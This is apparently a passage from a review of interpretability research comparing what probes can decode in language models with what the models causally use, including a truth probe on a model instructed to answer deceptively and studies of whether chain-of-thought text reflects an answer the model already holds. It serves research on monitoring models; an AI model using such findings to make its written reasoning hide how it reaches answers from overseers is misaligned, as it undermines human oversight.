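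Some of the large effects in the table come from the removal method. BERT's activations have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions destroys nearly all the information in them. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties. In its INLP run, removing random directions did more damage than removing dependency relations or the 45 parts of speech, so the method could not show that BERT used either.

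Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then tried two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average activation and the average of all the others. LEACE also removes few directions, and it mathematically guarantees that no linear classifier can recover the property. Word accuracy was 86.8% after LEACE removed dependency relations, 71.0% after it removed parts of speech divided into 45 categories, and 90.2% after it removed parts of speech divided into 12. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy at about 94% each time. BERT's output step therefore uses all three properties, though it depends on them much less than the original figures suggest. The researchers did not repeat the test for phrase boundaries, but removing those in the original experiment did not reduce accuracy, so collateral damage can't explain that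 result.

Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from earlier layers. With the target word hidden, removing the 12 parts of speech had the largest effect around layer 3 and in layer 12, but probes could decode them accurately only towards the last layers. Removing phrase boundaries had the largest effect between layers 5 and 7. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in its middle layers and only retain them afterwards. If so, a probe on the final layer would detect information that BERT no longer uses there.

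### Properties that a network never needed

Another approach is to train a network on a task for which a property is useless, then probe for that property. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) did this with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help to choose an answer. They trained comparison networks on the same number of pairs in mixed tenses.

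Probes then classified new sentences by tense. Training and testing used different verbs so that the probes could not memorise individual words. Accuracy was 78–83% for the networks that had seen only the past tense and 80–83% for the others, compared with 50% for guessing. Results were similar when probes classified subjects and objects as singular or plural.

Most of this information came from the networks' pretrained word embeddings. When the embeddings started from random values, accuracy for tense fell to 60–63%, still above chance. Whether tense had varied in the training data again made little difference.

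In an artificial version of the task, the network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b". Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, which did not affect the answer. Probes still detected the presence of "c" well above chance, though less well in networks with shorter activations, which had less room for irrelevant information.

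These experiments establish that a property is useless by controlling the training data, not by changing activations and measuring the effect on the output. They used networks that predate transformers. A strict equivalent would be hard to run on a modern language model, because tense is of some use in predicting all kinds of text. The results still show that probes often succeed on variables a network doesn't need.

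### Locating a fact and editing it

One kind of causal evidence may also fail to predict another. Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, adds noise to the embeddings of a subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", then restores activations one at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer. Researchers used it to choose which layers to edit to change a fact, and took successful edits as confirmation that they had found where the model stored the fact.

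*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared causal tracing results with editing success and found that tracing gave no useful guidance about which layer was best to edit. Edits could succeed in layers that tracing had not picked out, so a successful edit only weakly confirms a location. It doesn't show that edits work better where the tracing effect is stronger, that the model can be changed only in that layer, or that no other layer would do better.

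Causal tracing finds activations that carry information about the subject on a particular run. An edit can succeed by writing something into the residual stream that later layers act on, without changing the place where the original fact came from. A causal finding from one intervention therefore has to be tested again before anyone relies on it for another.

### Counting objects, layer by layer

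Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probing and activation patching across the layers of a vision transformer, which treats small patches of an image as tokens. An extra token, CLS, collects information from the patches and provides the final answer. They trained a 12-layer model to count black shapes on a grid, from one to ten, and it learned to do this perfectly.

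In the main patching experiment, one image contained objects A and B and the other only A. Huang and Chang copied the activation for A from the first image into the second. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from one to two, even though both images contained A. The reverse copy changed the answer from two to one. They found the same pattern in 20 pairs of images.

| Token and depth | Can a linear probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
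|---|---|---|
| Object, middle layers | Weakly | Yes |
| Object, final layers | Yes, over 90% | No |
| CLS, middle layers | Yes, about 90% | No |
| CLS, final layers | Yes | Yes |

The final-layer object tokens have no effect because attention has already moved the relevant information from them to the CLS token. The model computes its answer from the CLS token alone, so the object tokens cannot affect the answer after the last attention step. The CLS result in the middle layers is less clear because the object tokens are still sending information to the CLS token at that depth, which may overwrite the patch. Patching the CLS token and the object tokens together would show whether the count already stored in the CLS token contributes to the answer.

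The middle-layer object tokens are the closest example of information that a model uses but a probe can't read. But the probes had to distinguish ten counts after training on about 750 images, with 768 numbers per activation, so a better-trained probe might have done better. The tokens may also hold something other than the total. When Huang and Chang copied the activation for a rectangle from an image with three objects into an image with only the rectangle, the model answered two but never three. The token evidently carried some evidence that there were other objects, and a probe trained to read the exact count is a poor test for such evidence.

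The experiments did not use a language model, but the results are relevant to language models because both are transformers, and the last position of a prompt plays much the same role as the CLS token. In a language model, information can also remain decodable at an early position after attention has finished copying it to later positions. The main difference is that an image patch can receive information from every other patch, not just from earlier ones, so the layers at which the count moves are unlikely to be the same in a language model.

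### Splitting a truth probe into features

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for a truth probe that Bürger and colleagues published in 2024. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when judging factual statements "True" or "False". At layer 20, the probe's direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98.

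Tiwari and colleagues used an SAE with 16,384 features to break the activations at this layer into parts. They ranked the features once by how closely they align with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer is to them:

$$c_i = w \cdot d_i, \qquad A_i = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_i}\right|, \qquad M = \text{logit(True)} - \text{logit(False)}.$$

Here $w$ is the probe's direction, $d_i$ the feature's decoder direction and $z_i$ its activation. The first ranking uses the absolute value of $c_i$. Twelve features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance. But 88 of the 100 features closest to the probe were not among the 100 that the answer was most sensitive to.

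They then removed groups of features and counted how often the model's answer changed. Removing 16 features from the top of both rankings changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model still always answered "True" or "False", so garbled output did not cause the changes.

Part of this gap results from the selection method, because Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer and excluded influential features from the probe-only group. The gap shrank when they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, shared features changed 12.2% of answers and probe-only features changed 8.5%.

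A further comparison, with 16 features in each group, helps to show what the selection contributed.

| What they removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Features that contribute most to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features with the highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
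| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the 16 most sensitive features changed only 5.4% of answers, so sensitivity alone does not explain the effect of the shared features. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in a feature, and removing a feature that is barely active changes the model's activations very little.

Tiwari and colleagues found the most effective group of features using the probe, without any information about the model's answers. They searched for the few features that together best reproduce the probe's reading, taking into account both their alignment with the probe and how strongly they fire. Removing these 16 features changed almost as many answers as removing the probe's entire direction, which changed 18.1%. The probe's direction therefore captures something the model uses. Ranking features by alignment alone would be the wrong way to look for it, because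 that ranking can favour features that hardly ever fire. Tiwari and colleagues limit their conclusion to this kind of ranking, a narrower claim than their title suggests.

Removing 16 shared features also changed the model's answers mainly in one direction. Among 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". The share of factually correct answers fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, which implies that about 74 of the 90 changes made a correct answer wrong. Most of the affected statements must therefore have been true, as we would expect if the features carried evidence of truth. This is evidence against the explanation that the features encourage the model to answer "True" whatever the statement. However, the model might also have been less certain of its answers to the affected statements, in which case any push towards "False" would have changed those answers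 first.

### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

Steering a model with a probe's direction tests whether that direction can make the model write about the concept the probe detects. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, tests detection and steering separately. Difference-of-means directions were best at detecting concepts. Asking for the concept in the prompt was best at steering, and SAE features were not competitive at either task.

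Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, tested steering on ten easy topics, such as coffee, chess and yoga, in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. Linear probes trained on pairs of contrasting sentences reached 100% test accuracy for every topic in every model. The researchers then steered the models on 210 open-ended prompts and checked whether the topic appeared in the next 30 tokens.

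The probes steered poorly despite their perfect accuracy. They and the SAE features needed much larger changes to the activations than the logit lens did. The logit lens method raised the score of the topic's own token and converted the new scores back into an activation. It introduced the topic in about 50% of cases, and the tuned lens, which adds a learned transformation, did so in about 60%. Both kept the text close to its normal coherence. Prompting again did better than every method that changes activations.

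The test suits the lenses, because the lens direction for "yoga" comes from the weights that produce the word "yoga", and steering counts as successful if that word appears. The lenses could not be used to make a model answer in French, because no single token corresponds to doing so. The lens directions were almost perpendicular to those from probes and SAEs, even where both succeeded in steering. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that probes and SAEs tend to capture what the preceding text was about, whereas lenses capture what the model is about to write. They also suspect that the probes learned spurious patterns from their training sentences.

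Arad and colleagues (2025) drew the same distinction among SAE features. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports their finding that the features that detect a concept in the input are not the ones that control it in the output. Labels are usually based on the passages that activate a feature, so they identify input features. Someone who picks a feature for steering by its label may therefore pick one that has little effect on the output.

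A description of when a neuron activates can miss its effect on the output. When an MLP neuron is active, it adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the name "John" for both a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John, and from the inputs alone the neuron seems to respond to two unrelated subjects.

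Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. So many neurons that seem to mix concepts may look simpler when researchers examine what they write. But what a neuron writes is not the same as its effect on the answer. Shone and Dunlap tested effects by switching neurons off, and usually had to change many of them before the model got a fact wrong.

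In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by both what activates them and what they write. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In the experiments by Bhalla and colleagues, by contrast, the probes had perfect detection but weak steering. These results suggest that a method's rank on one task poorly predicts its rank on the other.

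### Steering with four known concepts

In ordinary text, nobody knows the full list of concepts that a feature might affect. Mueller and colleagues avoided this problem by generating sentences from an artificial grammar with four labelled concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. An example is "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings", which is active, present, positive and about science. They trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using up to 382,884 such sentences.

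The SAEs separated the concepts well by correlational measures. Most features responded to only one concept, and simple classifiers could recover every concept from the features. The main weakness was that each concept was spread over many features, and the classifiers needed at least ten before their performance leveled off.

Mueller and colleagues then steered with one feature per concept value, such as positive sentiment, and used probes on the model's last layer to measure the effect on all the concepts. They defined a feature's selectivity as

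$$S_i = \frac{|\Delta_i|}{\sum_j |\Delta_j|},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the change in the log-probability of the intended value, and the sum covers the values of the other three concepts. A perfectly selective feature would leave the denominator at zero.

Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 in 11 of the 12 reported combinations of model, SAE design and training data. The combined side effects were therefore roughly three to four times as large as the intended effect. They were spread over seven to nine unrelated values, so each moved, on average, roughly 40–50% as much as the intended one. A few features had selectivity above 1, but the correlational scores did not indicate that the rest would interfere so much.

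When Mueller and colleagues steered with two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects ($R^2$ between 0.93 and 1.00). The features did not interfere with each other, but each still changed several concepts. Evidence that two features occupy separate directions therefore does not show that they have separate effects on the output.

Mueller and colleagues set each feature to five times its highest natural activation, which may have caused some of the interference. They also chose the features by a gradient-based estimate of their effect rather than by correlation with the concept, so the experiment doesn't test the features that best detect the concept. They measured the effects with probes, so some of the changes they recorded might never appear in the model's text. A useful follow-up would repeat the test at natural strengths and steer with all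 of a concept's features together.

### How often decodability was a good guide

These experiments include clear examples of decodable information that models use and of decodable information that they do not use. There is weaker evidence that models use information that is not decodable.

| Case | Example | Evidence from decoding | Evidence about use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable and used | Part of speech in BERT's final layer (12 classes) | 92% accuracy | Removal with LEACE costs 4 points of word accuracy, against 0.2 for random directions |
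| Decodable and used | Truth direction in Gemma-2-9B | AUC of 0.98 | Removal changes 18% of answers |
| Decodable and unused | Phrase boundaries in BERT's final layer | 83–85% accuracy | Removal causes no loss |
| Decodable and unused | Count in final-layer object tokens | Over 90% accuracy | Patching has no effect |
| Decodable and unused | Tense in networks trained only on the past tense | 78–83% accuracy | Tense could not help with the task |
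| Used but weakly decodable | Count in middle-layer object tokens | Low accuracy | Patching changes the answer |
| Used but weakly decodable | Part of speech around BERT's layer 3, with the word hidden | Probes read it accurately only in later layers | Removal has one of its largest effects here |

Amnesic probing is badly suited to finding the last kind of case, because it removes only what a linear classifier can find and would leave in place a property stored in any other form. Patching a whole activation does not have this limitation, but it rarely shows whether the model used the variable in question or something related to it, as with the count in the middle-layer object tokens.

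Nobody has measured how often models use decodable information across a large and representative set of variables. The closest evidence comes from the six properties studied in BERT. All six were decodable from the final layer, and removing each one hurt word prediction in four of the six cases. More precise methods have confirmed three of those four results and have not yet been applied to the fourth.

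Decodability was a worse guide to where a network uses information. In the counting model, probes and patching agreed for only one of the four combinations of token and depth, the CLS token in the final layers. In BERT, the layers where probes decoded part of speech best were not always those where removing it did the most harm. Within a single layer of Gemma, the features most aligned with the truth probe were mostly not those that most influenced the answer, although the probe's direction as a whole did affect it.

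These rates probably make decodability look like a worse guide to causal use than it generally is, because most of the researchers set out to show that information can be decodable without being used, and chose cases where that seemed likely. To get a fairer estimate, someone would have to fix a long list of variables, layers and positions in advance, then probe and intervene on all of them.

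## Reading the final answer partway through a chain of thought

A probe can sometimes predict a reasoning model's final answer when the model has written only a small part of its chain of thought. This early signal has at least four possible explanations, which make different predictions. One is that the answer is already fixed and the rest of the text has no influence on it. If so, people who check a model's reasoning by reading it could easily miss how the model reached its answer.

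| What the signal might be | What should then happen |
|---|---|
| A settled decision | Later reasoning doesn't change the answer, even if it contains mistakes. |
| A revisable guess | The model would give this answer if stopped now, but later reasoning can change it. |
| An imminent word | The signal follows whichever candidate the model is about to write, including ones it goes on to reject. |
| A property of the question | The signal is the same on every run of the same prompt, and changing it need not change the answer. |

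### Three ways to read an answer early

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on questions with four options. At points throughout each chain of thought, they used three methods to predict the letter that the model would eventually choose:

- An **attention-pooled probe** uses the activations of one layer at all the tokens so far.
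- **Forced answering** cuts the reasoning off and makes the model answer immediately.
- A **text monitor**, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, gets only the question and the reasoning so far. It names the answer that the text is leaning towards, or returns "N/A".

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps deliberating in writing without revealing an answer it is already confident in. They measured this by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rose during the reasoning. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam that mostly tests recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, and the monitor caught up only later. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, all three methods started near chance, and for DeepSeek-R1 they improved at similar rates.

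| Difference in slope | Probe vs monitor | Forced answering vs monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

This measure compares slopes, so a probe that stayed a constant distance ahead of the monitor would score zero. The monitor was also instructed to return "N/A" rather than guess too early, so some of its lag comes from that instruction. Forced answering is stronger evidence, because it needs no trained probe and shows that DeepSeek-R1 could usually have given its final answer to an MMLU question at the start.

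A linear probe on single activations predicted the letter of the final answer with 31.85% accuracy, compared with 87.98% for the attention-pooled probe and 28.24% for an attention-pooled probe trained on random labels. Boppana and colleagues conclude that a single activation at an arbitrary position does not consistently hold the answer. The attention-pooled probe could often predict the answer from activations at the question's tokens, before any reasoning had begun.

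Even a confident probe reading could be wrong about the final answer. One question asked for the output of a print statement in Python 3. The probe first predicted the option that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as DeepSeek-R1 went through the choices. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another option.

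Such reversals were uncommon on MMLU-Redux. In 215 of 522 traces, the probe started with at least 90% confidence and never fell below it. These traces had 0.020 reconsiderations, realisations or backtracks per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. Boppana and colleagues take this as a sign that these events usually reflect real uncertainty. They could not establish whether the text or the probe's reading changes first, because the order varied with the model, the benchmark and the analysis settings.

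The probe is useful even if the early answer is only a guess. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence preserved 97% of its accuracy on MMLU-Redux and saved 68% of the tokens. Stopping early without losing much accuracy requires only that the model would seldom have gone on to correct a wrong answer.

### Signals that exist before any reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for the answer at a single fixed position, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question. Difference-of-means probes predicted the final answer with an AUC of at least 0.988 for spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 for judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible, and 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction.

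The activation at the colon depends only on the prompt. If a model answers the same question "yes" on one run and "no" on another, the probe gives the same output both times. An AUC near 1 therefore shows that the prompt almost completely determines the answer, but not whether the activation encodes a choice or some property of the question that leads to the choice.

The probe must be detecting how the model interprets the question, not simply the correct answer. With chain of thought, Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered only 67% of the anachronism questions correctly. A perfect indicator of the truth would therefore predict the model's answers with an AUC of about 0.67, or somewhat more if the model erred mainly in one direction, but the probe's AUC was 0.988. Cox and colleagues reach a compatible view by passing the probe directions through the model's output step. The directions tend to favour words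 for general concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms. They suggest that the direction encodes a concept whose presence determines the answer, rather than "my answer is yes".

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) did a similar experiment on a choice of action in *Therefore I am. I Think*. Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B had to decide whether to call a software tool, such as a weather service. Just before the first reasoning token, linear probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark. The AUC fell early, about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then recovered to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's prediction before reasoning matched its prediction at the end in more than 80% of cases.

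Here too, the prompt contains a lot of information about whether the model will call a tool. In one benchmark, the list of available tools may be empty, which makes a call impossible. The other mixes requests that the tools can handle with requests that they can't. A probe could do well by detecting whether a suitable tool is present, which is a property of the prompt that the model would have to assess before making any decision.

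A property that a probe can read from a model's activations may not influence the model at all. For example, *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) describes a probe that predicts a question's difficulty from the activations for the prompt. Surface features of the text explained about half of the variance in the probe's readings. When the researchers pushed Qwen's prompt activations along the probe's direction, the readings in later layers shifted, but the model reasoned for just as long as before.

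### Changing the answer by steering

Cox et al. and Esakkiraja et al. both used steering to test whether their directions affect the outcome. Cox et al. added the probe's direction to push correct answers towards the wrong one. This changed more answers than adding random perpendicular directions of the same length in every combination of model and task, and the difference was especially large for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. But at high strengths, the random directions often changed about half of the answers, as guessing on a yes-or-no question would.

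Esakkiraja and colleagues report that steering reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. At the highest steering strengths, the rate ranged from 11% for stopping GLM-Z1-9B from calling a tool on one benchmark to 79% for making it call one on the other. Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions. In one example, a user asked to hear "Baby Shark" when the only available tool was a volume control. Qwen3-4B normally responded that it could not play music, but with steering it generated reasons to set the volume to 100 and did so.

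These experiments show that the directions can influence the outcome, but not that a choice made before the reasoning persists through it. Both groups computed the direction from activations before the reasoning and then added it at every later token, including those where the model gives its answer. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that some of the effect may come from steering the answer tokens directly. In the tool experiment, steering had more effect when Qwen3-4B reasoned than when it didn't. On one benchmark, it induced tool calls in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without. If the choice had been fixed beforehand, reasoning should have made little difference. Steering only the prompt tokens would be a cleaner test of whether an early choice persists.

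Cox and colleagues also had a language model grade the reasoning in responses where steering had made the answer wrong. Some responses contained a made-up premise, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player", to support the new answer. Others had true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow. Cox and colleagues use both patterns to argue that steering changes the answer without destroying the model's ability to reason. But in a random sample of 200 graded responses, 108 had both faults, so degraded reasoning probably accounts for much of the effect.

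Reasoning models may respond differently to steering. In GPT-OSS 20B, a probe predicted the model's final answers to the anachronism questions before it began reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9, but steering along the probe's direction changed barely more answers than steering along random directions.

### Changing the answer with different reasoning

If the model's answer is already fixed, misleading reasoning should not change it. Cox and colleagues took 50 correct responses for each model and task. They replaced the reasoning with either an ellipsis or a lightly edited version that implied the opposite answer, then had the model finish the response. The table gives the range across the five models.

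| Task | AUC before reasoning | Answers changed by ellipsis | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social behaviour | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

For anachronisms, the answer could be read almost perfectly in advance, and the models rarely needed the reasoning to reach it. But in every model, wrong reasoning changed more than half of the answers. Cox and colleagues call these answers "defeasibly" held, meaning that a contrary argument can change them. This is strong evidence that the answers were not settled, at least when someone else supplies the argument.

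A probe's failure to find an answer does not show that the model needs its reasoning to reach it. The probes did worst on logical deduction, and Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out the answer during the reasoning. But removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of the answers. The models could evidently produce many of them in the few tokens after the ellipsis, even though the probe could not read them at the colon.

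*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) reports a similar result for addition problems. It compares two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one with only supervised fine-tuning and one with all its training, on 100 problems with two-digit or four-digit numbers. When asked to answer immediately, the two versions were right 99% and 98% of the time. When forced to answer after two-thirds of a written solution, they were right only 17–22% of the time. With the whole solution, accuracy rose to 89–96%.

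Dalton doesn't think the models forgot the answer. Interrupted text may contain half-finished column sums, which push the model to output a partial result. Forced answering can therefore fail even when the answer would have been available a moment earlier. In a stricter test with longer sums, Dalton counted an answer as stable only if it was also correct at every later point. Halfway through the reasoning, at most 18.8% of the traces in any condition had a stable answer.

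Ten of the fine-tuned version's solutions ended in a wrong answer, although both versions could solve those problems without reasoning. When Dalton gave the complete wrong solutions back to the models, the fine-tuned version repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the fully trained one seven times, following the text even though they had access to the right answer.

In a small study, *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo read the model's activations with a second language model trained to answer questions about them. In five of six runs that ended in "drive", this tool still returned "walk" just before the recommendation. That would fit a default guess that the model revises late. However, even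 where the model had already written its recommendation, the tool returned "drive" in only three of those six runs, so the "walk" readings may reflect the tool's errors more than the model's guess.

### The commitment boundary

Even if an answer begins as a guess, the model may settle on it well before the reasoning ends. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the moment when this happens. They cut chains of thought off after each sentence $i$, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence $p_i$ in whatever it answered. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase:

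$$i^* = \arg\max_{1 \le i \le n}\,(p_i - p_{i-1}).$$

The largest increase was usually abrupt, although some increase would be the largest even if the rise were gradual. In GPT-OSS 20B, it was typically 4.6 times the second-largest. Its position depended mainly on the model. Depending on the benchmark, Gemma 4 26B reached this boundary after only 13–23% of the reasoning tokens, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43–68%.

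Before the boundary, GPT-OSS 20B often went through other answers to maths problems, assigning them an average probability of 0.69 before dropping them. A probe trained to read "the answer" at those points could detect a clear, high-confidence signal for an answer that the model would later drop.

Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary "epiphenomenal", a by-product that doesn't influence the answer. To test this, they changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on AIME 2025 problems by up to five. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. When they changed half of the numbers, the model kept its answer in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively.

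The comparison is biased towards finding that the later text doesn't matter. When Scalena and colleagues changed numbers after the boundary, the reasoning before it was intact and could still support the answer. When they changed numbers before the boundary, they also removed everything that followed, so the model could not correct the error in later steps. Even so, changing half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers, which suggests that the later text has some influence.

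Confidence would also stay steady after the boundary if the model were checking its answer and the checks succeeded. A model that recomputes its result and gets the same number has no reason to change its answer, but it might have changed it if the numbers had differed. Inserting an error just before the boundary and letting the model continue would test whether the checking works. Scalena and colleagues caution that their results concern the answer a model gives when forced to answer, and that the later text may have other functions.

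They left out problems that the model solved without reasoning, so they could not have seen the pattern Dalton found, in which an answer is available at the start and then hard to elicit. Their results describe problems where reasoning helps, and an early commitment would be most surprising on those problems.

### The candidate about to be named

A model that reasons about several candidate answers writes them out, which gives probes another source of signal. Suppose a model working on the tungsten question writes "74 plus 6 is 80, not 79". It predicts each token from the final-layer activation at the previous position, so the activation just before "79" must favour "79", even though the model is rejecting that answer. A probe could read "79" clearly there. When the next candidate is the final answer, accuracy alone can't show whether the probe has detected a decision or the next word.

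Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separate the two with a method they call emission-controlled dual-target probing. They choose positions just before the model names a wrong candidate for the first time, and before it has named the right one. At these positions they train the same kind of reader twice, once to predict the next candidate $M$ and once to predict the final answer $F$. For each candidate $k$, the reader computes a score

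$$s_k = (Ux)^\top (V a_k),$$

where $x$ is the normalised activation, $a_k$ is an activation that represents the candidate, and $U$ and $V$ are small trained matrices that map both to four numbers. The candidate with the highest score is the prediction.

The two targets have different chance levels. With $K$ candidates, a guess at the final answer is right $1/K$ of the time. The next candidate is always a wrong one, so a reader that had learned only to avoid the right answer would score $1/(K-1)$. The "emission gap" subtracts the appropriate chance level from each accuracy:

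$$\Delta = \big[\mathrm{Acc}(M) - \mathbb{E}[1/(K-1)]\big] - \big[\mathrm{Acc}(F) - \mathbb{E}[1/K]\big].$$

The main task, DecisionDepth, consists of artificial puzzles in which nothing on the surface distinguishes the right candidate from the others. Han and colleagues used only traces that ended in the right answer. They also tested logic puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, a public benchmark, where some positions came after the model had written the right answer.

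| Model and task | Next candidate (chance) | Final answer (chance) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) | 0.575 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logic puzzles | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) | 0.511 |

In Qwen3.5-4B, the reader almost always recovered the wrong candidate that the model was about to name, but it did barely better than chance on the final answer. This pattern was already present at layer 20 of 32, where accuracy was 0.906 for the wrong candidate and 0.212 for the final answer. It is therefore not limited to the last layer, where one might expect it because that layer has to predict the next token.

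The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. Sixteen tokens before the model first named the answer in its conclusion, accuracy was 0.182. It rose to 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before, then fell to 0.389 two tokens after. Someone who measured accuracy only at the peak might think they had found the point where the model decided on its answer.

The reader might also have missed a final-answer signal. To check, Han and colleagues added the correct candidate's own representation to the activations at several strengths and retrained the reader each time. In Qwen3.5-4B, it reached 0.975 at full strength, 0.317 at a tenth and 0.249 at a thirtieth, compared with 0.221 when nothing was added. The reader can therefore detect quite a weak signal of this form, but the test can't rule out an answer stored in another direction or in a nonlinear form.

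These results show that words the model is about to write produce a strong signal, but on the DecisionDepth task there was no early answer signal for this to explain. The reader for the final answer performed at chance both at the prompt (0.178) and halfway through the reasoning (0.181), perhaps because the model had not worked out the answer yet. Han and colleagues trained separate readers for the final answer and the next candidate, so they didn't measure how often an ordinary answer probe would predict the next candidate instead of the final answer. They could measure this by training a probe on many positions and testing it just before the model names a wrong candidate.

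### A case where the final answer is easier to read

Han and colleagues found the opposite order in Qwen3-8B. They fixed the rules for this experiment in advance, after two attempts with other models had failed their validity checks. The model reasoned about MMLU questions, and an attention-pooled reader like the one in *Reasoning Theater* used all the tokens so far. This time they defined the next candidate as the first option letter within the following 64 tokens, and they analysed every position where it differed from the final answer.

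At layer 22, the reader for the final answer beat a constant guess by 0.628, and the reader for the next letter beat it by 0.230. Several further analyses suggest that the answer signal was real:

- On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the reader predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time.
- The reader still beat a constant guess by 0.402 at positions before the model had referred to any option.
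- Repeating the most recently mentioned letter gained only 0.175, so the reader wasn't just copying earlier text.

The two gains are not directly comparable, because the final answer stays the same throughout a trace while the next letter keeps changing. That alone makes the next letter harder to predict. But the experiment shows that a strong answer signal can exist when the model is not about to write the answer.

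Han and colleagues cannot say why the order reversed, because the model, task, positions and reader all changed together. They tried to separate these factors by running two models on both tasks with the same method. On MMLU, Qwen3.5-4B also gave a stronger signal for the final answer at layer 19, in an analysis they label exploratory because an earlier training check had failed. On DecisionDepth, the reader for the next candidate did not train reliably for either model, so they reported no accuracies. A simpler reader had recovered the next candidate in Qwen3.5-4B with 97% accuracy on the same task, though under different conditions, so the training failure doesn't show that the information was missing.

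### Interventions that failed their own checks

Han and colleagues also tried to test whether either signal affects what the model does. First, they steered layer 20 of Qwen3.5-4B in the direction that would most increase the reader's preference for a chosen candidate. As a check, they applied the same steering where the model was about to give its final answer. The answer should have been easy to change there, but it changed in none of 400 cases. They therefore drew no conclusion from the steering about a causal role.

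They then replaced the whole layer-20 activation before one candidate's name with the activation from before another candidate's name in the same trace. The model named the other candidate next in 70.0% of cases, against 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when they left the activations alone.

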